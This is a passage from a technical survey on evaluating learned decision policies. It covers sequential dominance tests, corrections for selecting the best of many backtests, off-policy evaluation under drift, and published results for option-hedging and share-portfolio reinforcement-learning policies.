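Arnold and colleagues developed tests for dominance that remain valid under continuous monitoring. In their simulations, older tests, including Linton, Maasoumi and Whang's, exceeded their stated error rate when applied repeatedly as data arrived. The new tests also use bets. To test the claim that A dominates B, choose a threshold z and stake a share λ of the current wealth on each episode. The wealth is multiplied by

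1 + λ if only A's outcome is at or below z,
1 − λ if only B's is,
1 otherwise.

If A dominates B, A is no more likely than B to fall to a threshold z or below, so a bet that A is more likely to do so cannot make money on average. Arnold and colleagues divide the wealth among bets at many thresholds and reject dominance at the 5% level when the total reaches 20 times its starting value.

Suppose A's outcome is at or below some bad threshold in 12% of episodes and B's in 5%, independently. The best stake at that threshold is 44% of wealth, and wealth growing at the typical rate for that stake reaches 20 after about 190 episodes. A hedger with twelve separate 21-day periods a year would need more than 15 years to observe that many.

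These tests assume that the pairs of outcomes are independent and come from one fixed distribution, which rules out drift. The betting argument would still hold if both distributions changed, as long as A dominated B on every date, given everything known by then. A rejection would then mean only that dominance failed at some time, which is as weak a conclusion as in the Sunday example.

| Method | What it requires of the data over time |
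|---|---|
| Diebold-Mariano, original version | Stationary differences |
| Diebold-Mariano, in Giacomini and White's framework | Distributions may change, but distant observations must be nearly independent |
| Moving-block bootstrap | Blocks from different parts of the record must be interchangeable |
| Two-stage bootstrap | Windows must resemble independent draws from one set of conditions |
| Fluctuation test | The average difference may change, but the variance must be stable over the record as a whole |
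| Confidence sequence | Any change is allowed, but differences must be bounded |
| Subsampling test for dominance | Stationary outcomes |
| Sequential test for dominance | Independent pairs from one fixed distribution |

### The best of many candidates

All of these methods assume that the analyst chose the two policies before seeing the results. Suppose instead that an operator tests 100 policies, none of which is any better than the benchmark, and reports the best. If their results are independent and roughly normal, the expected score of the best of N worthless policies, in standard errors, is approximately

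z(N) = (1 − g)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + gΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)),

where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the normal distribution, g is 0.577 and e is 2.718. For N = 100 this is about 2.5. The best policy exceeds 1.96 standard errors about 92% of the time. To keep the chance of a false discovery at 5%, the threshold would have to be about 3.3.

That threshold is too strict when the candidates are similar, as they usually are when they differ in only a few settings. Halbert White's "reality check", published in 2000, uses a block bootstrap that resamples the same dates for all candidates and recalculates the best score each time, so the critical value reflects the candidates' similarity. Rossi and Inoue's correction for trying many training windows works on the same principle.

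David Bailey and López de Prado's deflated Sharpe ratio (2014) applies the formula for z(N) to trading strategies. Despite its name, it is a probability:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − aSR + (k − 1)SR²/4) ).

SR is the selected strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of returns, a is their skewness and k is their kurtosis. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and is 3 for a normal distribution. SR₀ is the Sharpe ratio that the best strategy would be expected to reach by luck, and it equals z(N) times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios of all the strategies tried.

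Suppose the best of 100 strategies has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,000 trading days, and the 100 ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. Luck alone would produce a best ratio (SR₀) of about 1.27. With normally distributed returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.68. If this had been the only strategy tried, SR₀ would be zero and the formula would give 0.999. The calculation treats returns as independent over time, so autocorrelation can make even the deflated figure too optimistic.

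The probability of backtest overfitting instead measures whether choosing the best past performer works at all. The usual estimate takes every candidate's returns over the same dates and proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the record into an even number of blocks, for example 16.
2. Select half of the blocks and find the candidate with the best performance on them.
3. Rank that candidate against all the others on the remaining blocks.
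4. Repeat for every possible selection of half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
5. Report the share of selections in which the chosen candidate ranks below the median.

If all candidates are equally worthless, the expected share is about 50%. A low share means that rankings persist from one half of the data to the other, but not that the best candidate is profitable, because one policy can consistently lose less than the rest.

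Drift can make this share misleadingly low. Suppose one policy earns 3 per period in the first half of the record and loses 1 per period in the second, while all the others earn nothing. Without noise, about 87% of the 12,870 selections mix early and late blocks evenly enough for this policy to come first on both sides. But an operator who chose it at the midpoint would have lost money from then on.

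Both corrections also depend on a complete count of what was tried. If a researcher tested 100 reward functions but kept the results of only ten, z(N) would be calculated as about 1.6 instead of 2.5, and the selected policy would look better than the evidence justifies.

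## Estimating outcomes from logged data when the policy never ran

All of these tests use each policy's outcome on each test date. In a rolling evaluation, the analyst usually has to calculate that outcome because the policy never ran. Zernikov did this by replaying old prices, which works only under conditions that many other policies don't meet.

### The replay assumption

Let X₁, …, X_T be the observations in the record, such as daily prices. A replay gives the outcome a policy would really have had if two conditions hold:

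1. X₁, …, X_T would have been the same whatever the policy did.
2. X₁, …, X_T and the policy's actions are enough to calculate the outcome.

The actions may still change the policy's own position, such as the hedge already in place, because the analyst can calculate that too.

Both conditions are reasonable for a small trade in a liquid market. Suppose that buying 1% of a day's trading volume raises the price by 0.05%, that the effect is proportional to the size of the order, and that a policy's expected profit is 0.3% per trade. An order for 0.01% of the volume moves the price by 0.0005%, which is negligible. An order for 20% moves it by 1%, more than three times the expected profit. Prices after the larger order would also differ from the recorded ones, so the policy would have received inputs that are not in the record.

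For recommendations, the second condition fails because a log contains a user's response only to the film the site showed. The first may also fail, since what people watch can change what they want next. Medical treatment has both problems. The Perth hospital's forecasts satisfy the first condition only while staff do not act on them. If a high predicted chance of admission made doctors more likely to admit a child, the number of admissions would depend on the model.

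### Reweighting the log

Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy, called the logging policy, to estimate how another policy would have performed. The standard method, importance weighting, requires that the logging policy chose its actions partly at random, with known probabilities. Suppose a website showed one of two articles to each of 1,000 visitors, and a new policy would show the second article more often.

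| Article | Visits | Clicks | Logging probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

The weight is the new probability divided by the logging probability. Write π(a|x) for the new policy's probability of action a in situation x, β(a|x) for the logging policy's, and r for the reward. The estimated average reward is

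(1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/β(aᵢ|xᵢ)] rᵢ.

Here the estimate is (80 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5)/1,000 = 17%, compared with 12% in the log. *When People Change their Mind* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2019) proves that the estimate is correct on average if the environment does not change. Each action appears in the log with probability β, so multiplying by π/β gives π, the action's probability under the new policy.

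The method loses precision when the two policies differ. These 1,000 weighted visits have an effective sample size of about 390. If the site had never shown a third article, no weighting could estimate how it would have done.

When an episode has several decisions, its weight is the product of their ratios. Suppose the logging policy tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions at each of 21 steps, and the new policy always takes the same action in a given situation. Only about one logged episode in two million follows the new policy throughout, and that episode gets a weight of about two million. Dividing by the total weight instead of n makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias, and it can't make up for a log with few or no episodes that follow the new policy.

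### The whole outcome distribution

Multiplying each return (an episode's total reward) by its weight gives the right mean but the wrong distribution. A loss of 6 with a weight of 0.5 would become a loss of 3, which may never have happened. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, weight the count of each outcome instead. If Gᵢ is the return of episode i and ρᵢ its weight, the estimated probability of a return of at most y is

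F̂(y) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ 1[Gᵢ ≤ y].

| Return | Weight | Share at or below, logged | Share at or below, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

We can compute quantiles and tail means from the last column. The median falls from 2 to 1, while the mean of the worst half rises from −1.6 to −0.4. The weights add up to 5 here, but in general they do so only on average, so F̂ can end above or below 1.

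To put a confidence band around F̂, Chandak and colleagues choose several thresholds y. At each one, the true probability that G ≤ y is the mean of ρ × 1[G ≤ y], so an ordinary confidence interval for a mean applies. They split the allowed error rate among the thresholds, then bound the distribution between thresholds using the fact that a cumulative distribution never decreases. The band is valid for any number of independent episodes.

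Every distribution inside the band is compatible with the data, so the worst of them gives a lower bound on any measure. Suppose returns must lie between −10 and 10, and the band allows at most a 10% chance of −5 or less and a 50% chance of 0 or less. The worst compatible distribution puts 10% at −10, 40% just above −5 and 50% just above 0. The mean is therefore at least −3, the median at least −5 and the mean of the worst 20% at least −7.5, all with the same overall confidence. The bound on the worst 20% depends heavily on the assumed minimum. If returns could fall to −100, that bound would drop to −52.5, while the bound on the median would not change.

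Chandak and colleagues tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a simulated recommender and a navigation task, with 30 trials each. Their bounds on the mean were competitive with bounds designed only for the mean, and their bounds on the variance often needed a tenth as much data as a specialised method. Bounds on the variance and tail mean took more data to tighten than those on the median. Bootstrap intervals were much narrower but lacked the guarantee. All these methods need known logging probabilities, and the variance of their estimates can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in an episode.

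### Estimating the recent past

Importance weighting corrects for a change of policy but not for a change in the environment. Jagerman and colleagues assume that a policy's expected reward changes by at most k per observation. The average expected reward over a log of t observations can then differ from the current value by up to k(t − 1)/2. With k = 0.0001 and 10,000 observations, the difference can reach about 0.5 on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

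Their sliding-window version averages only the last τ observations, which limits the bias to k(τ − 1)/2 but makes the variance proportional to 1/τ. A window of 1,000 visits reduces the largest possible bias to 0.05 but has ten times the variance of the full log. Their other version uses all the observations, with weights that decline exponentially with age. On two recommendation datasets, both versions were much more accurate than the full average when preferences changed.

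Choosing the window length involves the same trade-off as for the rolling mean, except that importance weights add noise. By the cube-root rule for steady drift, if weighting multiplies the variance of each observation by eight, the best window is twice as long, so the estimate lags further behind.

An interval around a sliding-window estimate can be seriously misleading, because its width reflects variance and not bias. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, use old data in a different way. They fit a model of rewards to the old data, calculate what it predicts for the new policy, and correct this with the weighted errors in the newest data:

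average prediction + (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/β(aᵢ|xᵢ)] (rᵢ − predicted rᵢ).

If last year's model predicts a click rate of 17% but the weighted errors this month average −4 percentage points, the estimate is 13%. A poor model makes the estimate noisier but not wrong on average. Liu and colleagues also rescale the model's predictions using the new data, which helps if, for example, all click rates have halved. The rescaling introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

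Liu and colleagues tested their method on film ratings from about 2,000 active users, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. The action was a genre, and the reward was the user's average rating for it during the period. Adding even one past period to a sliding window made the nominal 95% confidence intervals invalid. The new method's confidence intervals had the intended coverage and were narrower than those based on the latest period alone. But they assume that the dates of change are known and that rewards are constant between those dates, and averaging each user's ratings within a period made these assumptions hold in the test.

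### Extrapolating a trend

An operator usually wants to know how a policy will do next month, and a good estimate of its current performance may not predict that. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous and colleagues, 2017) calculates an importance-weighted estimate for each past episode and forecasts the next value with a standard time-series model.

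Their first test used a simulated car whose acceleration declined with wear over 20,000 episodes. The forecasts had a root mean squared error of 17.2, compared with 68.2 for averaging all past estimates. On marketing data from a company's website, where the outcome was orders per visit, the forecasts had an error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0068 for the average. However, averaging all past estimates is a weak baseline under drift, and they did not compare their forecasts with a sliding window. The marketing errors also measure distance from later estimates, because the policy's true performance was unknown.

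Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, fit a smooth curve to the past estimates by least squares, in a method called Prognosticator. With a straight line and four past episodes, the forecast for the fifth is

−0.5J₁ + 0 × J₂ + 0.5J₃ + J₄,

where Jᵢ is the estimated performance in episode i. A policy that would have earned 10 every time has a forecast of 10. One that would have earned 3, 5, 7 and 9 has a forecast of 11, although it was worse in every past episode. No average with positive weights could rank it first.

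Extrapolation also magnifies noise. If the four estimates are equally noisy and independent, this forecast has six times the variance of their average. The method also assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the policy's actions do not affect the change. In three simulated tasks, policies trained to maximise the forecast generally performed better under fast drift than policies trained on all past data weighted equally or on only the latest data. But each method's result was the best of 2,000 combinations of settings, so an operator who had to choose settings in advance would probably do worse.

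*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* applies the same idea to the whole distribution by forecasting the probability that the return falls below each threshold. In a simulated recommender with 1,000 past episodes, bounds that ignored drift failed when users' interests changed quickly. The forecast bounds were more accurate but wider. If the trend is unknown, one can assume that no cumulative probability will change by more than ε and widen the band by ε everywhere. This makes bounds on tail measures much looser. With ε = 0.05, the worst 5% of returns could all lie at the minimum possible return, so the lower bound on their mean is that minimum.

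### Using dates that resemble the future

A trend is not the only thing that can carry over. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use features of the date, such as the weekday or season, that past and future share. Let φ(t) be the feature at time t, t′ the future date and f a model of rewards fitted to the log. Their estimate is the average over the log of

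[1[φ(tᵢ) = φ(t′)]/p(φ(t′))] × [π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/β(aᵢ|xᵢ)] × (rᵢ − f(xᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ)) + the model's prediction for π at t′,

where p(φ(t′)) is the share of logged observations with the same feature as the future date. For a future Monday, only errors from past Mondays count, and each has an extra weight of about 7. The estimate is biased only to the extent that the coming Monday differs from past ones in ways that f fails to predict. Finer features, such as the weekday within each season, reduce this bias but leave fewer observations.

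In a simulation with one year of data and eight seasons, the method tracked the policy's changing value over the next year far better than estimates that assumed stationarity. It was also more reliable than Prognosticator. But the simulation repeated the same seasons in both years. When seasons accounted for 20% or less of the reward function, all the methods performed about equally well.

Shimizu and colleagues then trained policies on a month of logs from a Chinese video app and evaluated them on the following month. The reward was a user's watch time divided by the video's length. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds.

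| Method used to train the policy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Importance weighting | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Reward model with weighted correction | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Prognosticator | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Date features: weekday | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Date features: chosen from the data | 1.67 | 0.63 |

The best policy beats the reward model alone by 0.19, which is less than one standard error (about 0.22) if the runs are independent. The scores are off-policy estimates, and all ten seeds share the same test month. The result is encouraging but doesn't show that date features would help in other months.

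### Evaluating a policy that learns from its own data

In Zernikov's rolling evaluation, the version in use did not affect the prices that later versions trained on. But when a recommender retrains on its own log, its past choices determine what it can learn. Training on 70% of someone else's log and testing on the other 30% evaluates one trained version, not the procedure of retraining a recommender on data it gathers itself.

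Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulate that procedure by rejection sampling:

1. Take the next logged record for the current situation.
2. Calculate the ratio π(a)/β(a) for each possible action, where π is the learning algorithm's current policy, and let M be the largest ratio.
3. Accept the record with probability π(a)/(Mβ(a)), using the action that the logging policy took.
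4. If accepted, give the reward to the algorithm and let it update its policy. If rejected, discard the record, and the algorithm learns nothing from it.
5. Repeat until the data run out.

In the website example, M is 3.5, so the analyst accepts every record for article B and about 11% of those for article A. This leaves about 286 of the 1,000 records, and 70% of them are for article B, as if the algorithm had chosen the articles.

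Another version accepts or rejects whole episodes, so it does not need a correct description of the situation. A third groups records into queues by situation and action, then draws from those queues, and it works when the logging probabilities are unknown. Mandel and colleagues tried all three on data from 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions. With four decisions per episode and a partly random learning algorithm, the whole-episode version could follow the algorithm for an average of 261 episodes before the data ran out, while the version described above could follow it for 174.

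Stopping a simulation when the data run out can bias the estimates. If the logging policy nearly always chose one action, simulations in which the algorithm chooses the other tend to end early. Averages for later episodes then come mostly from runs in which the algorithm's choices matched the log. In the whole-episode version, fixing M in advance removes this bias but usually leaves very few accepted episodes.

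Mandel and colleagues assume a stationary environment and shuffle the log, so their method does not test adaptation to drift. Keeping the records in date order would not fully solve this, because if the analyst accepts one record in 3.5, the environment changes 3.5 times as much between the algorithm's updates as it would in real use. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) calls evaluating a changing policy "nonstationary policy evaluation", even though the environment is stationary.

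### When the policy causes the drift

Estimation is hardest when a policy's own actions change the environment. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call change from outside "passive", change caused by past actions "active", and a mixture "hybrid". In their example, a robot gets a daily reward of 8 for a task if it walks and 10 if it runs, but running wears out its motors and lowers both rewards from then on.

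Suppose each day of running lowers the rewards for both running and walking by 1%. Running gives 25% more reward than walking on any given day, so a method that compares the two each day always picks running. But by day 48, a robot that has always walked has more total reward than one that has always run.

Extrapolating past performance does not solve this. After the robot has run for 23 days, the reward for walking has fallen from 8 to about 6.35. A trend fitted to those days predicts a further fall, because it describes how walking's reward changes while the robot runs. But if the robot walked from then on, the reward would stay at about 6.35.

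The method that Chandak and colleagues propose, OPEN, estimates how a policy's performance would change if that policy were in use. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the policy's performance in each past episode by importance weighting.
2. Weight each pair of consecutive episodes a second time, by how likely the policy was to take the actions in the first episode. This corrects for the effect of those actions on the second episode.
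3. Regress performance in one episode on performance in the previous one.
4. Apply the fitted relation repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

Step 3 needs a correction because the estimates from step 1 are noisy, and noise in the input of a regression pulls the slope towards zero. If the noise varies as much as real performance does, the slope is half what it should be. OPEN therefore predicts each estimate from the previous one, which is uncorrelated with the noise in the current one, and uses the prediction as the input.

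Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on the robot, a car that wears out with hard driving, a diabetes simulator with passive change, and a simulated air-ambulance service with hybrid change. In the robot example, it correctly forecast that performance would fall faster after a switch to a policy that ran more often. Across the four simulations, it often predicted future performance considerably better than methods that ignored change or treated it as passive. When change was fast, high variance sometimes still made its errors large.

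Weighting twice makes the shortage of relevant data much worse. In the coin-toss example, about one episode in two million matched the new policy, but both episodes would match in only about one consecutive pair in four trillion. OPEN is therefore practical mainly when episodes are short or the new policy is close to the logging policy.

It also assumes that the probabilities for the policy's next performance depend only on its current performance and the policy in use, and that this relationship stays the same over time. A change of motor supplier would violate this assumption. It would also fail if the robot earned 8 on one day because its motor was worn and on another because the floor was rough, since only the wear will last. Using several past episodes as inputs can help tell such cases apart.

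Reweighting cannot recover an effect that is absent from the logged data. If the motor fails completely at a level of wear that the robot never reached, a forecast based on gradual decline will be too optimistic for a policy that runs every day.

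## Results for hedging and portfolio policies

The evaluations below replay past prices over periods of about four to seventeen years, and their results range from large gains to none.

### Nine years of hedging against Black-Scholes

In each episode, Zernikov's policy hedges one call that the trader owns, with a strike between 85% and 115% of the index level and 30 to 90 days to expiry at the start. For test year Y, the network trains on 20,000 episodes drawn from all years up to Y − 2. The table gives the learned policy's result minus the Black-Scholes result on the same episodes. Differences in variance are percentages. A dagger marks differences significant at the 5% level under the two-stage bootstrap.

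| Test year | Reward | Mean result | Mean of worst 5% | Downside variance | Ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.946† | 0.150 | 0.236 | −55%† | −16% |
| 2016 | 1.302† | 0.061 | 0.136 | −35%† | −3% |
| 2017 | 0.409† | 0.046† | 0.037 | −15%† | +21% |
| 2018 | 0.523 | 0.054 | 0.167 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | 1.205† | 0.119† | 0.102 | −43%† | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.498 | 0.308 | 0.045 | −49%† | −1% |
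| 2021 | 1.674† | 0.120† | 0.082† | −36%† | +15% |
| 2022 | −1.905† | −0.016 | 0.047 | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | 0.095 | 0.087† | 0.057 | −15%† | +69%† |

Downside variance was lower in every year, and significantly lower in seven. The reward was significantly better in five years and significantly worse in 2022. Ordinary variance was never significantly lower, and in 2023 it was significantly higher.

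The reward for a day is 0.3 minus 20 times that day's loss, so a deficit of 1.905 means about 0.095 more in accumulated daily losses per episode. Profits and losses appear to be in percent of the index level. The average final result in 2022 was only 0.016 lower, because larger gains on other days offset most of the extra losses.

Zernikov's two additional training runs per year gave similar results. Downside variance was significantly lower in six years in one run and in five years in the other. In all three runs, reward was significantly worse in 2022, by 1.9 to 3.2 units, and ordinary variance was significantly higher in 2023.

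The daggers describe individual trained versions, so to judge the retraining procedure we can treat each year as a single observation. The logarithm of the downside variance ratio averages −0.42, a reduction of about 34%, with a standard error of 0.08 if the years are independent. This is strong evidence of an improvement. The reward gain averages 0.53 with a standard error of 0.40, so it could easily be due to chance. The clearest improvement is therefore in downside variance, which the networks were not directly trained to reduce.

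### When hedging less fails

The learned policy's average hedge ratio was below the Black-Scholes delta in every test year, by between 0.009 (2017) and 0.052 (2020). The gap was largest when implied volatility was high and for calls with a strike above the index. For calls with a strike far below the index, the policy sometimes sold more of the index than the Black-Scholes hedge required.

The learned policy hedges less than Black-Scholes, which replaces one kind of loss with another. About 42% of Black-Scholes' daily losses came on days when the index and the call rose but implied volatility fell, so the short position lost more than the call gained. The learned policy lost less on such days. The largest share of its losses, 41%, came on days when the index, the call and implied volatility all fell.

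In 2022 the index fell by 19.9%. The index and the call fell together in 54.7% of the daily hedge intervals, the highest share in any test year. In those intervals, the learned policy's short position recovered 92% of the call's average loss, compared with about 101% for Black-Scholes. This lowered the policy's reward by 5.47 units per episode relative to Black-Scholes, of which it regained 3.56 on other days. Higher implied volatility gave little protection, since the call gained value on only 5.5% of the days when the index fell and implied volatility rose.

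In 2023, the learned policy left 69% more variance than Black-Scholes, but the increase in risk was small because Black-Scholes left almost none. Implied volatility hardly moved with the index that year, so the call's price followed the index closely and Black-Scholes offset almost all of its movement. The call's results had a variance of 5.713 and the hedge's had a variance of 5.254, but their combined variance was only 0.049. The learned policy left about 0.083, which raised the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.29. In 2020, both policies left a variance of about 1.7.

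### Whether the policy dominates Black-Scholes

The learned policy would second-order dominate Black-Scholes only if its mean, and its tail mean at every level, were at least as high. In 2022 its mean was lower, so it did not dominate on the observed figures. Black-Scholes did not dominate either, because its worst 5% of outcomes were worse on average than the learned policy's.

In the other eight years, the learned policy had a higher mean overall, a higher mean in the worst 5% of outcomes, and a lower downside variance. This does not establish dominance, because its mean in the worst 1% or 30% of outcomes could still be lower. The difference in the worst 5% is significant only in 2021. The higher ordinary variance in 2023 does not rule out dominance, because large gains also increase variance.

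An analyst would need the outcomes of individual episodes to settle the question. Zernikov has published the code, so someone with the option data could compare the integrated quantiles for each year or calculate a violation ratio. Either measure would cover only final results, however. In 2020 the learned policy's average final result was 0.308 higher, but its accumulated daily losses were slightly larger, which matters to a trader who has to cover losses every day.

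### Simpler rules and older versions

Zernikov also used symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit data well, to approximate each year's network. The formula for 2017 adds m − 1.045 to the Black-Scholes delta, where m is the index's forward price divided by the strike, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a call with m = 1, it lowers the hedge ratio by 0.045.

Zernikov fitted and selected the formulas without using the test year. Their average reward was 1.131 higher than that of Black-Scholes, about twice the network's gain of 0.528, and they significantly reduced downside variance in eight of the test years. This suggests that the useful part of what the networks learned is fairly simple and that some of the rest is noise. But the formulas' reward was significantly lower than that of Black-Scholes in 2022, and their ordinary variance was significantly higher in 2023.

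Even simpler corrections captured part of the gain. Multiplying the delta by a constant chosen on the previous year's data improved the average reward but not downside variance. A correction in the style of Hull and White, which adjusts the delta for the usual relation between the index and implied volatility, came within 0.144 of the network's average reward. The network's downside variance was significantly lower than this correction's in three years and significantly higher in none. Much of the reward gain over Black-Scholes may therefore come from the weakness of that benchmark, while the reduction in downside risk is harder to reproduce with simple corrections.

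To see how policies age, Zernikov also ran every trained version in all later years up to 2023 without retraining. Including the original test years, this gives 45 combinations of version and year. Downside variance was lower than under Black-Scholes in 36 of the 45, significantly so in 13. New versions, tested in their original test years, had significantly lower downside variance in seven of nine cases. In the 36 later combinations, it was lower in 27 but significantly lower in only six. Age may not be the only reason for this difference, because 15 of the later combinations fall in 2022 or 2023, when even new versions improved downside variance only slightly.

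Zernikov set trading costs to zero and valued options at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, so the results do not show how the policies would compare if the trader had to pay for each adjustment. The number of test episodes ranges from 75 in 2015 to 759 in 2022, with 632 in 2023. The largest reduction in downside variance comes from 2015, the year with the fewest episodes. Training samples all available episodes with equal probability, so years with more option data have more influence on later versions.

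### A hedge trained on simulated prices

The policy in *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* learned from 360,000 simulated episodes instead of past prices. The episodes came from the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly but tends to return to a long-run level. The researchers fitted this model to S&P 500 option prices on each of 251 trading days in 2018, then tested the policy on market data from January 2019 to July 2022.

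Here the trader has sold a call and hedges it for 60 trading days with the index and a second call that expires later. Trading costs are 0.01% for the index and 1% for the second call. The benchmarks are the Black-Scholes delta hedge, which uses only the index, and the standard delta-vega hedge, which also holds enough of the second call to offset changes in implied volatility. The table gives the standard deviation of the final result as a percentage of the initial index level.

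| Test year | Separate windows | Index only | Standard delta-vega | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.306 |
| 2020 | 4 | 2.182 | 1.032 | 0.718 |
| 2021 | 4 | 0.581 | 0.255 | 0.378 |
| 2022 | 3 | 0.319 | 0.365 | 0.458 |
| All | 15 | 1.174 | 0.560 | 0.484 |

Over the whole test, the learned policy also had smaller extreme losses. Its worst 5% of episodes lost 0.97% on average, compared with 1.84% for the standard delta-vega hedge. Most of the advantage comes from 2020, when 45 of the standard hedge's 60 worst episodes occurred. Outside 2020, the standard hedge reduced the standard deviation by 28% relative to the index-only hedge, while the learned policy reduced it by 19%. The overall ranking thus depends heavily on four of the 15 test windows. The researchers caution that 15 windows, shared among 1,193 episodes, are too few to distinguish the mean profits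 from zero.

The index-only hedge had the smallest spread in 2022. This is consistent with Zernikov's results, where rises in implied volatility offset little of the call's losses that year, although the option contracts and test dates differ.

The policy's behaviour on market data reflects the simulator. On average, the policy held 0.77 units of the second option, while the standard hedge held 0.70. In the Heston model, a change in volatility moves the implied volatility of short-dated options more than that of long-dated ones, so offsetting the change requires more of the long-dated option. Simulation solves the shortage of training data, but the policy then depends on how well the simulator describes the market.

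This test covers one policy, trained four times with different seeds and never updated, so, unlike Zernikov's evaluation, it does not test a retraining procedure.

### Share portfolios in three markets

Kashif and Ślepaczuk (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diversified Portfolio Management Across Global Equity Markets*, tested five designs of a policy that divides money among shares. They applied each design to the Nasdaq-100, Nikkei 225 and Euro Stoxx 50 indices, using historical membership lists. Each of the 16 rounds used a rolling five-year window for training, one year for validation and one for testing. The test results cover April 2009 to March 2026 and include trading costs of 0.02%.

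All five designs choose only among the shares whose prices have risen most over the past 120 trading days. Three of the designs can hold cash. Two of these three use a recurrent network, which processes past observations in sequence, and the third uses a transformer, which weighs all recent observations against each other. One of the recurrent designs first decides how much to put into shares and then chooses among them. The other two of the five designs must stay fully invested, and their reward is the return relative to an index fund.

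The policy is not retrained in every round. Instead, Kashif and Ślepaczuk calculate the current version's Sharpe ratio on the new validation year and retrain if it is negative or falls below

median of recent ratios − ½ × their standard deviation,

where "recent" means up to the last five rounds. They also retrain if a version has been kept for too many rounds in a row. If the last three ratios were 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, the threshold would be about 0.72.

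This rule responds largely to noise. A one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1, so even if nothing changed, the ratio would fall below the threshold about a third of the time. A poor version can also have a high ratio in a strong market, because these policies mostly own shares.

The table gives yearly Sharpe ratios over the whole test record. The equal-weight portfolio holds the same preselected shares as the learned policies. The minimum-variance portfolio uses the weights that would have given the lowest volatility in the past.

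| Policy | Nasdaq-100 | Nikkei 225 | Euro Stoxx 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold an index fund | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Equal weights, adjusted monthly | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Minimum variance, adjusted monthly | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Recurrent network, all weights set at once | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Recurrent network, cash decided first | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
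| Fully invested, 10 or 20 shares | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Fully invested, 20 shares | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

In the American and Japanese markets, equal weights beat all five learned designs. In Europe, only one design beat them, and by a narrow margin. The learned weights therefore added little to the initial selection of rising shares.

No design had a significantly higher mean return than buy-and-hold in any market. For the Sharpe ratio, the lowest p-value was 0.072, for the European policy that decides on cash first. The same policy had a p-value of 0.062 on a second measure that also accounts for the largest drawdown (fall from a peak). Both p-values are below the 10% significance level that Kashif and Ślepaczuk chose, although they report no significant differences. But they ran 30 such tests, and about three would fall below 10% by chance if the policies were no better than buy-and-hold.

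Regressing each policy's returns on those of the index fund gave more favourable results in Europe. For four of the five designs, the return not explained by the fund was significantly positive, at roughly 5% a year. However, the fund trades in New York, which closes several hours after the European exchanges, so its daily returns don't fully match those of the European shares. This mismatch can make a policy look less dependent on the market and inflate the unexplained return. The Japanese benchmark is also a fund traded in New York, and it tracks a different index from the Nikkei 225. Both funds are priced in dollars, and the description of the data mentions no currency conversion, so exchange rates may explain part of the apparent advantage over buy-and-hold.

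Kashif and Ślepaczuk split the record into three broad regimes:

- From 2009 to 2013, the learned policies that could hold cash slightly beat buy-and-hold on the Nasdaq-100, with Sharpe ratios of 1.30 to 1.32 against 1.27. On the Nikkei 225, only one of the three did, at 0.59 against 0.57.
- From 2014 to 2019, they trailed on the Nasdaq-100, at 0.86 to 0.94 against 1.06. On the Nikkei 225, the two recurrent policies scored 0.52 and 0.59, well above buy-and-hold at 0.25 and equal weights at 0.44.
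- From 2020 to 2026, they trailed again on the Nasdaq-100, at 0.56 to 0.59 against 0.72. On the Nikkei 225, minimum variance did best, followed by the recurrent policies, with buy-and-hold last.

On the Euro Stoxx 50, every learned design beat buy-and-hold in all three periods on the measure that includes drawdowns. The policy that decides on cash first was the best strategy there from 2020 onward.

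Kashif and Ślepaczuk conclude that learned policies add the most value in uncertain times. The European results after 2020 fit this conclusion, but the Nasdaq-100 results for the same years do not, and the learned policies did especially well on the Nikkei 225 in 2014–2019. Three long calendar periods also give little basis for a general rule about regimes.

### A market-neutral portfolio

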